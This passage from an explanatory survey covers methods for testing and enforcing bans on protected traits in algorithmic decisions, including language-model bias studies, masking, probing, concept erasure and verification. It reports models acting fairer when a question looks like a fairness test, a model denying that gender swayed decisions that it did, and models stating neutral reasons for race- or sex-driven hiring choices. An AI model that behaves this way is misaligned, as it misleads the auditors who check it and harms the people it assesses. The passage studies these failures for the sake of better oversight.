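A test that finds no flips only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If a system that gives consistent answers shows no flips in *n* randomly chosen cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 applications that limit is 1%, which for a lender with a million applicants could still mean 10,000 decisions that depend on sex. The limit also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. A model that used race only for applicants with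 some unusual combination of debts would probably pass.

### What a changed label leaves out

A blind model automatically passes a test that changes only the trait, so a tester looking for proxies has to change other facts too and decide which ones. Changing an applicant's race but not her address, school or savings may describe a very rare kind of person, such as a Black resident west of the river in the segregated town. The training data includes few such people, so the model's answer is partly a guess. But if the tester changes her savings as well, the decision may change for a reason the lender is allowed to consider.

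Medical cases raise the same problem. A tester cannot change a pregnant patient to a man while holding everything else fixed, and white patients with sickle cell disease are rare in the United States.

A decision that flips when the tested fact changes can also be justified. Triage software should correct the coma score of a woman who has never been able to speak, but doing so would make it fail a counterfactual test on disability. The test shows that a fact affected the decision, and someone still has to judge whether the system was allowed to use it.

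Language models may also recognize a test. Their developers train them to respond carefully when race or sex comes up, and a question that names a patient's race for no apparent reason looks like a check for prejudice. A model might then show less bias in the test than with a real patient whose race it has to infer.

### Emergency patients and patients in pain

In the largest medical test of this kind, in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. One version of each case had no personal details, and the others added some, such as the patient's race, income, sexuality or lack of housing. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, with many differences between versions.

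*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models were much more likely to send patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even when these weren't clinically necessary. They were far more likely to offer CT and MRI scans to patients labeled high-income than to those labeled lower-income. Prompts meant to reduce the bias worked in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

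Some of these changes are hard to classify as help or harm. Faster care may benefit a patient, while an unnecessary procedure exposes her to risk without benefit. Lack of housing may also be a legitimate reason to change a plan that depends on resting at home. The researchers therefore compared the models' answers with doctors' judgments and with each model's own answer to the version without an identity, as Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes. That comparison makes the findings more worrying than a flip rate alone would.

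Young and Matthews found almost no differences by race or sex when they tested how language models treat pain, in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). American doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a model could learn to do the same from medical text. The study covered 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some of them in several settings. Each model rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The patients were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and men or women. Some case descriptions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them with a name.

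The main study used 50 cases written by a clinical expert and six the researchers drafted with a language model. It made 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient with the same illness, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 50 expert cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences within individual models passed a weaker correction, and all six favored Black patients whose race was stated in the case.

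The results for opioids are less certain. An earlier part of the project, which tested four models on only the six drafted cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids. In the main study, most differences were smaller than ten points, but several models recommended an opioid for almost everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear.

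The project also shows that a test can mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it, so the test would have found no bias even if the models were biased. Later, the model Gemma rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of that difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's. A tester who had used only the name Greg Baker might have reported a bias against white men.

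The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For white men in the expert cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital that checked its software only for equal treatment could miss this difference between models.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Omar's. Omar's team asked about many kinds of care and included income, housing and sexuality, whereas Young and Matthews asked short questions about pain. The commercial models in the pain study were also mostly small, cheap versions. Young and Matthews cite a separate audit of emergency triage, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority but race did not.

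### Whose proposal a model supports

Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, studied choices with no correct answer. They wrote scenarios in which two people propose different decisions, each serving a different value, such as security or achievement. In one version, a man makes the first proposal and a woman the second. In another, the man and woman swap proposals and everything else stays the same. They also reversed the order of the proposals, because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first.

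Swapping the sexes changed the decision in 8.1% of cases on average across seven models, ranging from 5.6% for Qwen3-Max to 9.9% for Llama 3 8B. In most of these cases, the model supported the woman's proposal both before and after the swap. Qwen3-14B did so in 98.5% of the cases where its decision changed. Random changes would have split about evenly between the woman and the man, so noise cannot explain this.

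The average effect was smaller because most decisions didn't change. Qwen3-14B supported women's proposals 54.6% of the time overall and men's 45.4%. Llama 3 8B changed its decisions slightly more often, but the changes favored one gender less consistently, so its overall split was only 52.7% to 47.3%. Changes were more common when the two values were close to each other and when the consequences were severe, which suggests that gender mattered mainly when the model had no strong preference.

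The researchers also asked each model whether gender had influenced its decision. GPT-4o mini always answered no, even when swapping the sexes had changed its choice. The two Llama models usually reported an indirect influence. Asking the model therefore can't replace the swap test.

### Prices for lives

Another way to test a model is to ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and infer from its choices what it seems to value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required the model to pick between two described states of the world, and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a score, or utility, fitted so that the scores predicted the choices as well as possible.

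Some outcomes involved a number of lives, *N*, in a particular country, *X*. For these the researchers fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*, *X*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X.

The slope *a*_X shows how much the number of lives matters, and *b*_X shows how much the model favors country X for a given number of lives. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. Mazeika and colleagues observe that the same model may produce a denial of any such preference when asked directly.

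Hospital software that ranked patients this way would break any ban on considering nationality, but the exchange rates probably don't measure anything so definite. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power (*b*_X − *b*_Y)/*a*. When the number of people saved has little effect on a model's choices, *a* is small, so even a mild preference for one country produces an enormous rate. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a strong preference based on nationality or a weak response to how many people live.

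The forced choice is another weakness, since a model that valued two lives equally still had to pick one. Averaging over both orders of the options helps if the model always picks the first, because it then comes out as indifferent. It doesn't help if the model breaks ties by a faint association with a country's name. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that GPT-4o's preferences between countries largely disappeared when they let it answer that the options were equal.

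In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, applied the same method to newer models and found that most still valued people unequally, including by race, though Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing everyone equally. These results are open to the same objection about forced choices. It is also unclear whether a model would act on these preferences. In a separate test with open-ended questions, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

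### Hiding identity in a puzzle

If models are careful about race only when someone mentions it, a test that states the patient's race will make them look fairer than they are. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested this by changing how a model learns someone's identity. It used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options and one person affected by the choice. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a friend, bullying students and must either report it or stay silent. Three people marked which option was better for the affected person, regardless of whether it was right. In this dilemma, silence is better for the colleague.

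Each model answered three versions. The neutral version gave no identities. In the direct version, four people, A to D, had labels such as "man, Asian" and "woman, Hispanic", and the model had to choose assuming first that A was the bullying friend, then that B was, and so on. In the puzzle version, the model had to work out the same labels from clues, such as that A is not a woman, that A and C have the same race, and that exactly two people are Asian. Every puzzle had only one solution.

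The researchers then counted how often an identity changed the neutral answer. The "against" rate is how often the model switched to the other option, among cases where it had sided with the affected person in the neutral version. The "in favor" rate is how often it switched to the person's side, among the remaining cases.

Averaged over 13 models and eight groups, the against rate rose by 4.4 percentage points when the puzzle replaced the label, from about 10% to 15%. The in-favor rate rose by only 0.9 points, from about 12% to 13%. The researchers left out a fourteenth model because it refused to answer most of the direct questions. They call the pattern "performative compliance", meaning that a model acts fairly when a question resembles a fairness test and less fairly otherwise.

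The models could solve the puzzles. On the hardest ones, every model gave the correct sex and race for at least 91% of people, and most did so for over 99%. Nearly all the failures were answers the software could not read, and leaving them out didn't change the results.

The gap appeared in most models at all three levels of puzzle difficulty, and the overall direction was usually the same when Shafiei and colleagues changed which person had which identity. When they reworded the question for six models, decisions against people usually outnumbered decisions in their favor. But they did not compare the reworded questions with and without labels, so this check provides little evidence about the effect of hiding an identity.

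The models differed widely. The table shows the in-favor rate minus the against rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means identities turned decisions against people more often than in their favor. For the third column of results, the researchers replaced the labels with first names typical of each group. For the last column, they used such names and added a puzzle about each person's favorite number and letter.

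| Model | Label stated | Label hidden in puzzle | Names only | Names and unrelated puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −4.9 | −15.5 | −22.3 | −14.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.5 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.1 | −2.1 | −8.3 | −1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.4 | +1.5 | +9.4 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.7 | −10.2 | −4.3 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 | not tested |
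| GPT-4o | −3.0 | +1.0 | −7.8 | not tested |

Hiding the label can change which model looks safest. With stated labels, Grok 4.1 favored men more than any other model did, by 13.5 points. When the label was hidden in a puzzle, the rate at which it decided against men doubled from 17.5% to 35.2%. GPT-4o treated people slightly better when it had to solve a puzzle. The researchers suggest that models with more safety training have smaller gaps, but the relationship is weak, and they measured safety training with a rough three-point score based on the developers' public documents.

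The gap might instead arise because solving any puzzle disrupts a model's judgment, and the last column was meant to test this. For the three small models at the top of the table, the unrelated puzzle reproduced 85% to 100% of the gap, so the effort of solving puzzles probably explains most of it. For DeepSeek and Gemini, it reproduced only 19% and 33%, and Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the missing label matters more in those models.

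That conclusion is shaky, because the version with the unrelated puzzle about favorite numbers has no labels either. If a missing label makes a model less fair, names should have the same effect with or without the puzzle. Gemini's score fell from +11.4 to −17.5 when names replaced labels, but returned to +10.4 when the researchers added the puzzle. Neither explanation predicts this recovery. A cleaner control would add an unrelated puzzle to the neutral version, with no names or identities.

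The results by group also fit poorly with hidden prejudice. If labels had been holding back a bias against minorities, removing them should have hurt minorities more. Instead, the against rate rose by 4.5 points for white people and 3.3 for Black people, and by 4.4 for men and 3.9 for women. The combined result for women got worse in 11 of the 13 models, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But one such result among the eight groups tested is not very surprising.

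Shafiei and colleagues argue that a general disturbance would have raised both rates equally. Two disturbances together could still produce the unequal increases they found. Suppose the puzzles made answers more erratic, adding 2.65 points to both rates, and also harsher, adding 1.75 points to the against rate and taking 1.75 off the other. The against rate would then rise by 4.4 points and the other by 0.9.

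Deciding against someone was also not clearly wrong in every case. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the affected person had behaved badly, like the bullying teacher, and the option that helped them was not the ethical one. The against rate includes only cases in which the model had chosen the option that helped the person before it was given any identities, which weakens this objection. A breakdown by how the person had behaved would still have helped.

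The study also did not measure whether the models thought they were being tested. A logic puzzle attached to a moral dilemma looks at least as artificial as a label. The version with names is closer to ordinary use, and results in that version got worse for eight of the 13 models and better for five. In the pain study, by contrast, switching from labels to names revealed no hidden bias against minority patients.

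The best-supported finding is that how a model learns a person's identity can change its decisions, often by more than they differ between groups. A test with stated labels is therefore a poor guarantee of how the model will behave when it learns identity another way. A hospital whose records convey race mainly through names should test its software with several names for each group.

### Testers need the forbidden fact

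The researchers tested the language models on invented people, so they could choose each person's race. Invented cases can't show how a lender's model treats its actual applicants. To test that, the tester has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the lender may have avoided collecting that information in order to obey the restriction.

European data protection law makes testing harder for some traits than for others. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. Sex and age are not on that list, so a company can test for sex or age discrimination under the ordinary rules. Consent is a poor basis for testing for ethnic discrimination, because the people who agree to answer may differ from those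 who refuse.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for providers of high-risk systems. They may process these sensitive data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why the data were needed, and delete them once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. Parliament and the member states agreed to a wider exception in 2026 but kept the requirement of strict necessity, which the Commission's draft would have relaxed.

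The exception allows a company to use sensitive data but doesn't oblige applicants to provide them. Where nobody has recorded race, testers often estimate it, as Coots and colleagues did for the American loan platform and as Colorado once proposed that life insurers should do. The standard American method combines a person's surname, *s*, with her neighborhood, *g*:

P(race | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(race | *s*) · P(*g* | race).

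Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood is home to one in 1,000 Black Americans and one in 9,000 white Americans. Someone with that surname who lives there is nine times as likely to be Black as white, so the method gives a 90% chance that she is Black.

Errors in these estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. If a lender approves 80% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 200 Black applicants, the true gap is 20 points. If the method assigns a random tenth of each group to the other, the measured gap is about 12 points, because each estimated group includes people from both.

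But the errors are rarely random, since the method relies on where people live. Suppose half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods, where the lender approves 50% of them, and half live elsewhere, where it approves 70%. If the method recognizes only the first half as Black and counts the rest as white, the measured gap is 29 points. A regulator might accuse the lender of a larger disparity than exists, and the test would not show how the lender treats Black applicants who live elsewhere.

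## Inspecting the system and building the restriction in

Outside tests can miss the few cases in which a system uses a forbidden fact. Someone with access to the system can check more, starting with the records that go into it.

### Masking the record

Since January 2025, California prosecutors deciding whether to charge someone with a crime have had to first read a version of the police report that hides direct signs of race. Software usually does the masking. Here a person reads the masked report, but a developer could mask records for a model in the same way.

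San Francisco's district attorney tried race-blind charging in 2019, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025). *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the software, which masked mentions of race, hair and eye color, names and locations. It also masked police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer works. It replaced each detail with a label such as "Victim 1", so that a reader could still tell the victim from the suspect, and it left phrases like "black jacket" unchanged.

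Masking hid race only partly. Given one case with a Black suspect and one without, a statistical model could tell which was which 92% of the time using the full file except for the recorded race, 75% using the masked file, and 63% using only the alleged crime. A member of the research team who read pairs of masked reports was right 70% of the time. A prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, so masking can't realistically push these figures below 63%.

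Prosecutors in the pilot decided each case twice. They read the masked report and recorded a provisional decision, then saw the full file a day or two later and explained any change. They reversed themselves in 144 of 416 cases, usually from charging to dismissing. The full file contained new evidence as well as the suspect's race, so the reversals don't show whether race mattered.

Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases they had first read masked and 52% of the others. After adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other differences, the researchers found no significant effect from masking. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so masking had little to correct, and the pilot was too small to detect a modest effect.

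The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) made two-stage review compulsory statewide. Prosecutors must document and explain any reversal, but they may exempt homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and several other categories. The law covers only "direct means" of identifying race, which in practice are explicit mentions of race, people's names and skin color.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own masking tool, bc2, which runs on a language model. California prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. After masking, 3.3% of a sample of 1,067 police reports still contained information the law requires prosecutors to hide. An early version of the tool had missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

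The tool's developers also measured how much evidence of an arrestee's race the law leaves in reports. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white arrestee and one about a non-white arrestee, a model that used every clue in the reports identified which was which 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% when what the law covers was removed, and to 63% when locations, hairstyles and eye color were also removed, as bc2 does. A model that knew little more than the alleged offense was right 53% of the time. A ban on direct mentions of race therefore left some strong proxies in place, especially addresses.

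These figures assume perfect masking. A language model rated each kind of racial clue in the reports, and the researchers then dropped the ratings for the kinds that masking would remove. A suspect's name may have influenced the model's rating of his clothing, for example, in which case masked reports reveal less than the figures suggest.

Nobody has yet published good evidence on whether the law changes charging decisions. Yolo County, which adopted masking in 2021, found no significant racial differences in charging, but that doesn't show what would have happened without masking. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), in *Blind Justice*, registered a randomized trial with about 49,000 planned cases. Walia and colleagues mention a trial that had recently finished, but they give no results.

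Masking also can't correct what happened before the prosecutor received the report. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighborhoods. Some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency, which masking prevents at the first stage. Walia and colleagues add that in a county where most suspects belong to one group, a prosecutor may assume that every masked suspect does.

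### Finding the fact inside a model

When the forbidden fact is spread through an X-ray or a person's way of writing, it is hard to mask, but a developer can look for it inside the model. A neural network turns each case into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation, and calculates its decision from them. A probe is a second, usually simple, model trained to predict the forbidden fact from those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The layer that Banerjee and colleagues trained to predict race from a disease detector's internal representation was a probe.

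A successful probe shows that the fact is readable, but the model might not use it. If a court's system adds a point for being Black and then subtracts it, a probe placed between the two steps will find race, even though race never changes a decision. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to whether a language model used it.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, describes a language model whose information about demographic groups hardly affected its answers. The model, Mistral-7B, had to predict how the groups would answer survey questions. A probe on one small component of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. But replacing the entire demographic identity in the question moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

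High probe accuracy may not even show that the model has inferred a user's traits. An earlier study trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internals, and took their success as evidence that the chatbot forms an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same traits almost as well from simple counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations, without using a language model. The conversations came from models playing users with those traits, so the wording itself revealed the traits.

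Researchers can test whether a model uses a fact by removing the fact from the representation and seeing whether the decisions change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did something similar by breaking a model's internal activity into features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

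### Erasing the fact

Concept erasure changes a model's internal representations so that a specified class of methods can no longer recover a given fact from them. Suppose a lender's model represents each applicant by two numbers, which we can plot as a point. The table shows these numbers for four applicants before and after the lender applies concept erasure to sex.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
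| Two women | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
| Two men | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 3) and (2, −3) |

The women's average position is (3, 0) and the men's is (1, 0), so the two averages differ only horizontally. The lender moves everyone to 2 on the horizontal axis, halfway between the two averages, and leaves their vertical positions unchanged, so both averages are now (2, 0).

The best-known method of this kind is LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in *LEACE* (2023). Let *μ* be the average of all the points, *δ* the difference between the two groups' averages, and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For a fact with two values, LEACE replaces each point *x* with

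*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*].

The fraction measures how far a point lies from the overall average in the direction that separates the groups, and the formula subtracts that amount. This edit changes the representation the least of all linear edits that make the two averages equal.

Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained in the standard way can do no better than give everyone the same score. In the example, it would give each applicant a 50% chance of being a woman. A hand-picked cut-off can still do better, since calling everyone whose second number is above 2 a man gets three of the four right. Squaring the second number identifies everyone's sex, because it gives 1 for both women and 9 for both men. LEACE doesn't protect against models that can do this, and the later layers of the lender's own network may be able to.

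*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two other limits of the guarantee. The guarantee holds for the data the developer used to fit the edit, but only approximately for new cases. It also applies to the population as a whole, so the fact may remain readable among people who are alike in some other way.

For example, suppose 90% of women and 80% of men repay their loans. Suppose also that women and men who repay have the same average representation, and so do women and men who default. Because the repayment rates differ, the overall averages for women and men can match only if repayers and defaulters also have the same average. A linear model then couldn't predict repayment at all. If the overall averages match and the lender still wants to predict repayment, sex must remain readable among repayers, defaulters or both.

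He and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays from patients with and without a collapsed lung. They used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and the diagnosis itself became harder to predict. A modified version that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy.

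Making the averages equal also constrains outcomes. If the last step of the lender's model is linear, LEACE gives men and women the same average score on the fitting data, even if women repay more often. A lender that only wanted to stop its model from using applicants' sex would therefore have imposed something close to demographic parity.

LEACE is also useful for testing whether a model relies on a fact, since the test must remove that fact and little else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with an older method that removes many directions one after another. In two of three cases, deleting random directions affected the model's main task more than the older method did, which casts doubt on conclusions drawn using the older method. LEACE did not have this problem.

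### Editing race and sex out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried a related edit on language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to offer the applicant an interview. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

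In a simple version of the task, the instruction worked, and the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

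Karvonen and Marks made the edit by first using a separate set of invented cases to find the model's average internal activity for each race and sex. They then moved the model's activity at every layer to the midpoint between the two averages, much as the lender did with its four applicants. The gaps in the open models fell to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

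The edit also worked when college affiliation served as a proxy for race. The researchers replaced the names with membership in an alumni group, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit shrank this gap too, although its information about race came only from other kinds of text. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. Masking would have required removing the college, which an employer may legitimately want to know.

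Earlier in 2025, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had removed only about half of the racial bias from two smaller models with a similar approach, and their edit transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks got more encouraging results, but they tested only two races and two sexes. They also measured average gaps, which can be small even if race changes individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Their edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't apply it.

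A later audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), supports the finding about which groups the models favor. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. Only one model favored white-sounding names, and it also favored men's names.

### Proving that an input never matters

An edit that works in every test may still fail on an untested case. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that changing the forbidden input can never change the decision. *FairQuant* (2024) defines two versions of this property, one for a single person and one for every possible input. The second is the anti-classification formula applied to everyone the model could assess.

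Consider a tiny network that decides on loans. Let *x* be an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, from 0 to 10, and let *z* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The network calculates

score = max(0, *x* − 4) − max(0, *z* − *x*)

and approves the loan if the score is above 1. Each "max" is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier can split the incomes into two ranges.

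1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives something from 0 to 1. The score is between −1 and 0, so the network refuses everyone.
2. If *x* is between 1 and 10, then *z* − *x* is never positive, so the second unit gives 0 for both sexes. The score does not depend on *z*.

Sex therefore never changes a decision, although it lowers the scores of the poorest women. The proof covers every income in the range, while a tester could try only some of them.

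The work grows quickly with the size of the network. Each unit is either active or at zero, so a network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Verifiers calculate upper and lower limits, as in the first range above, to rule out many combinations at once, but in a large network these limits may be too loose to settle the question. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out another difficulty, which is that most verifiers check that small changes to one given input don't change the output, whereas this property concerns every input.

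*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) says that researchers mostly apply formal methods to fairly simple, fully connected networks. A looser guarantee is possible for larger models. *FairZK* (2025) uses a model's parameters and some summary information about the inputs to calculate a limit on how unfair the model can be. It was the first such system to handle a model with 47 million parameters. Mistral Small, one of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited, has 24 billion parameters, about 500 times as many. Text is a further problem because a résumé has no separate input for race that a verifier could change.

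If a verifier finds a case in which sex changes the decision, the developer still has to fix the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) tries to avoid this by training the network so that the property holds from the start.

None of this helps with proxies. Any blind model passes automatically, as it does with the counterfactual test, even if it adds a point for living east of the river in the segregated town. *Fairify* (2022) can check a stricter property that allows the two people being compared to also differ slightly in a permitted fact, such as by five years of age, but this wouldn't catch the address either.

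More fundamentally, the verifier examines only the program, but whether location is a proxy for race depends on who lives where. If the town's Black and white residents swapped sides, the same program, with the same proof, would disadvantage the other group. Applying Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use therefore requires data about people as well as access to the model.

### Proving which model is in use

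A lender could have one model certified and then use another. Regulators could compare the two if lenders disclosed their models, but many companies treat them as trade secrets. A lender can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that would no longer match if the parameters changed. It can then issue zero-knowledge proofs, which let others verify statements about the committed model without seeing its parameters.

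In *FairProof* (2024), a lender gives a customer a certificate of how fair its model is for cases like hers. The lender also proves that it calculated the certificate correctly and used the same hidden model for every customer. Something similar might have helped Eric Loomis, who could not find out how much his sex had contributed to his COMPAS score. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, could have proved what score its secret model would give a woman with the same answers.

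OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), certifies the gap between groups on a particular set of test cases. An auditor can later check that the answers customers received came from the certified model. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that a company that chooses the test cases can forge data to make its model look fair. FairZK does not rely on a particular set of test cases, and it produced the proof for its largest model in 343 seconds.

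These proofs are only as useful as the property they certify. They also don't cover what happens outside the model, such as a loan officer entering a false income or overriding the result.

### Reasons that models write down

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this reasoning seems to be an easier way to check which facts they used. Karvonen and Marks tested this on models whose interview decisions clearly differed by race or sex. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case of a model giving race or gender as a reason.

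In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason at length, offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than to others. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed the decision. The model's reasoning never acknowledged this and gave neutral-sounding reasons instead, much as a biased manager might. Some of those reversals may have been random, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a gap in interview offers.

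Writing out reasons can still change what a model decides. When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap in the commercial models' decisions disappeared if the models had to reason first. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An auditor who finds race among a model's stated reasons has good grounds to investigate. If race isn't among them, that is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it, at least for decisions like hiring, where another plausible reason is easy to find.

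### Matching methods to restrictions

The table shows how far each method helps with the four things a restriction may forbid, taking race as the forbidden fact.

| Method | Collecting race | Giving race to the model | Letting race change the decision | Using a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No help, since the original record still exists | Prevents it, apart from missed details | Prevents direct use while the record stays masked | Removes only the proxies it masks |
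| Probing | Conflicts with a ban, since it needs race for a sample of people | Can show that race is readable, but not how it got there | Shows only that the model could use race | Can reveal that the model has reconstructed race |
| Concept erasure | Conflicts with a ban, since it needs race for a sample of people | No help, since it acts after the model receives its inputs | Reduced it in hiring tests, without a guarantee | Reduced the effect of college in hiring tests |
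| Formal verification | Compatible with a ban, since it needs no data about people | No help | Proves that it never happens, for small models with a separate input for race | No help |
| Cryptographic proof | Some versions need race for test cases | Can show that the certified model has no input for race | Shows that the model in use has the certified property | Helps only if the certified property covers proxies |
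| Written reasoning | Compatible with a ban | No help | Reveals it only if the model mentions race | Reveals it only if the model mentions the proxy |
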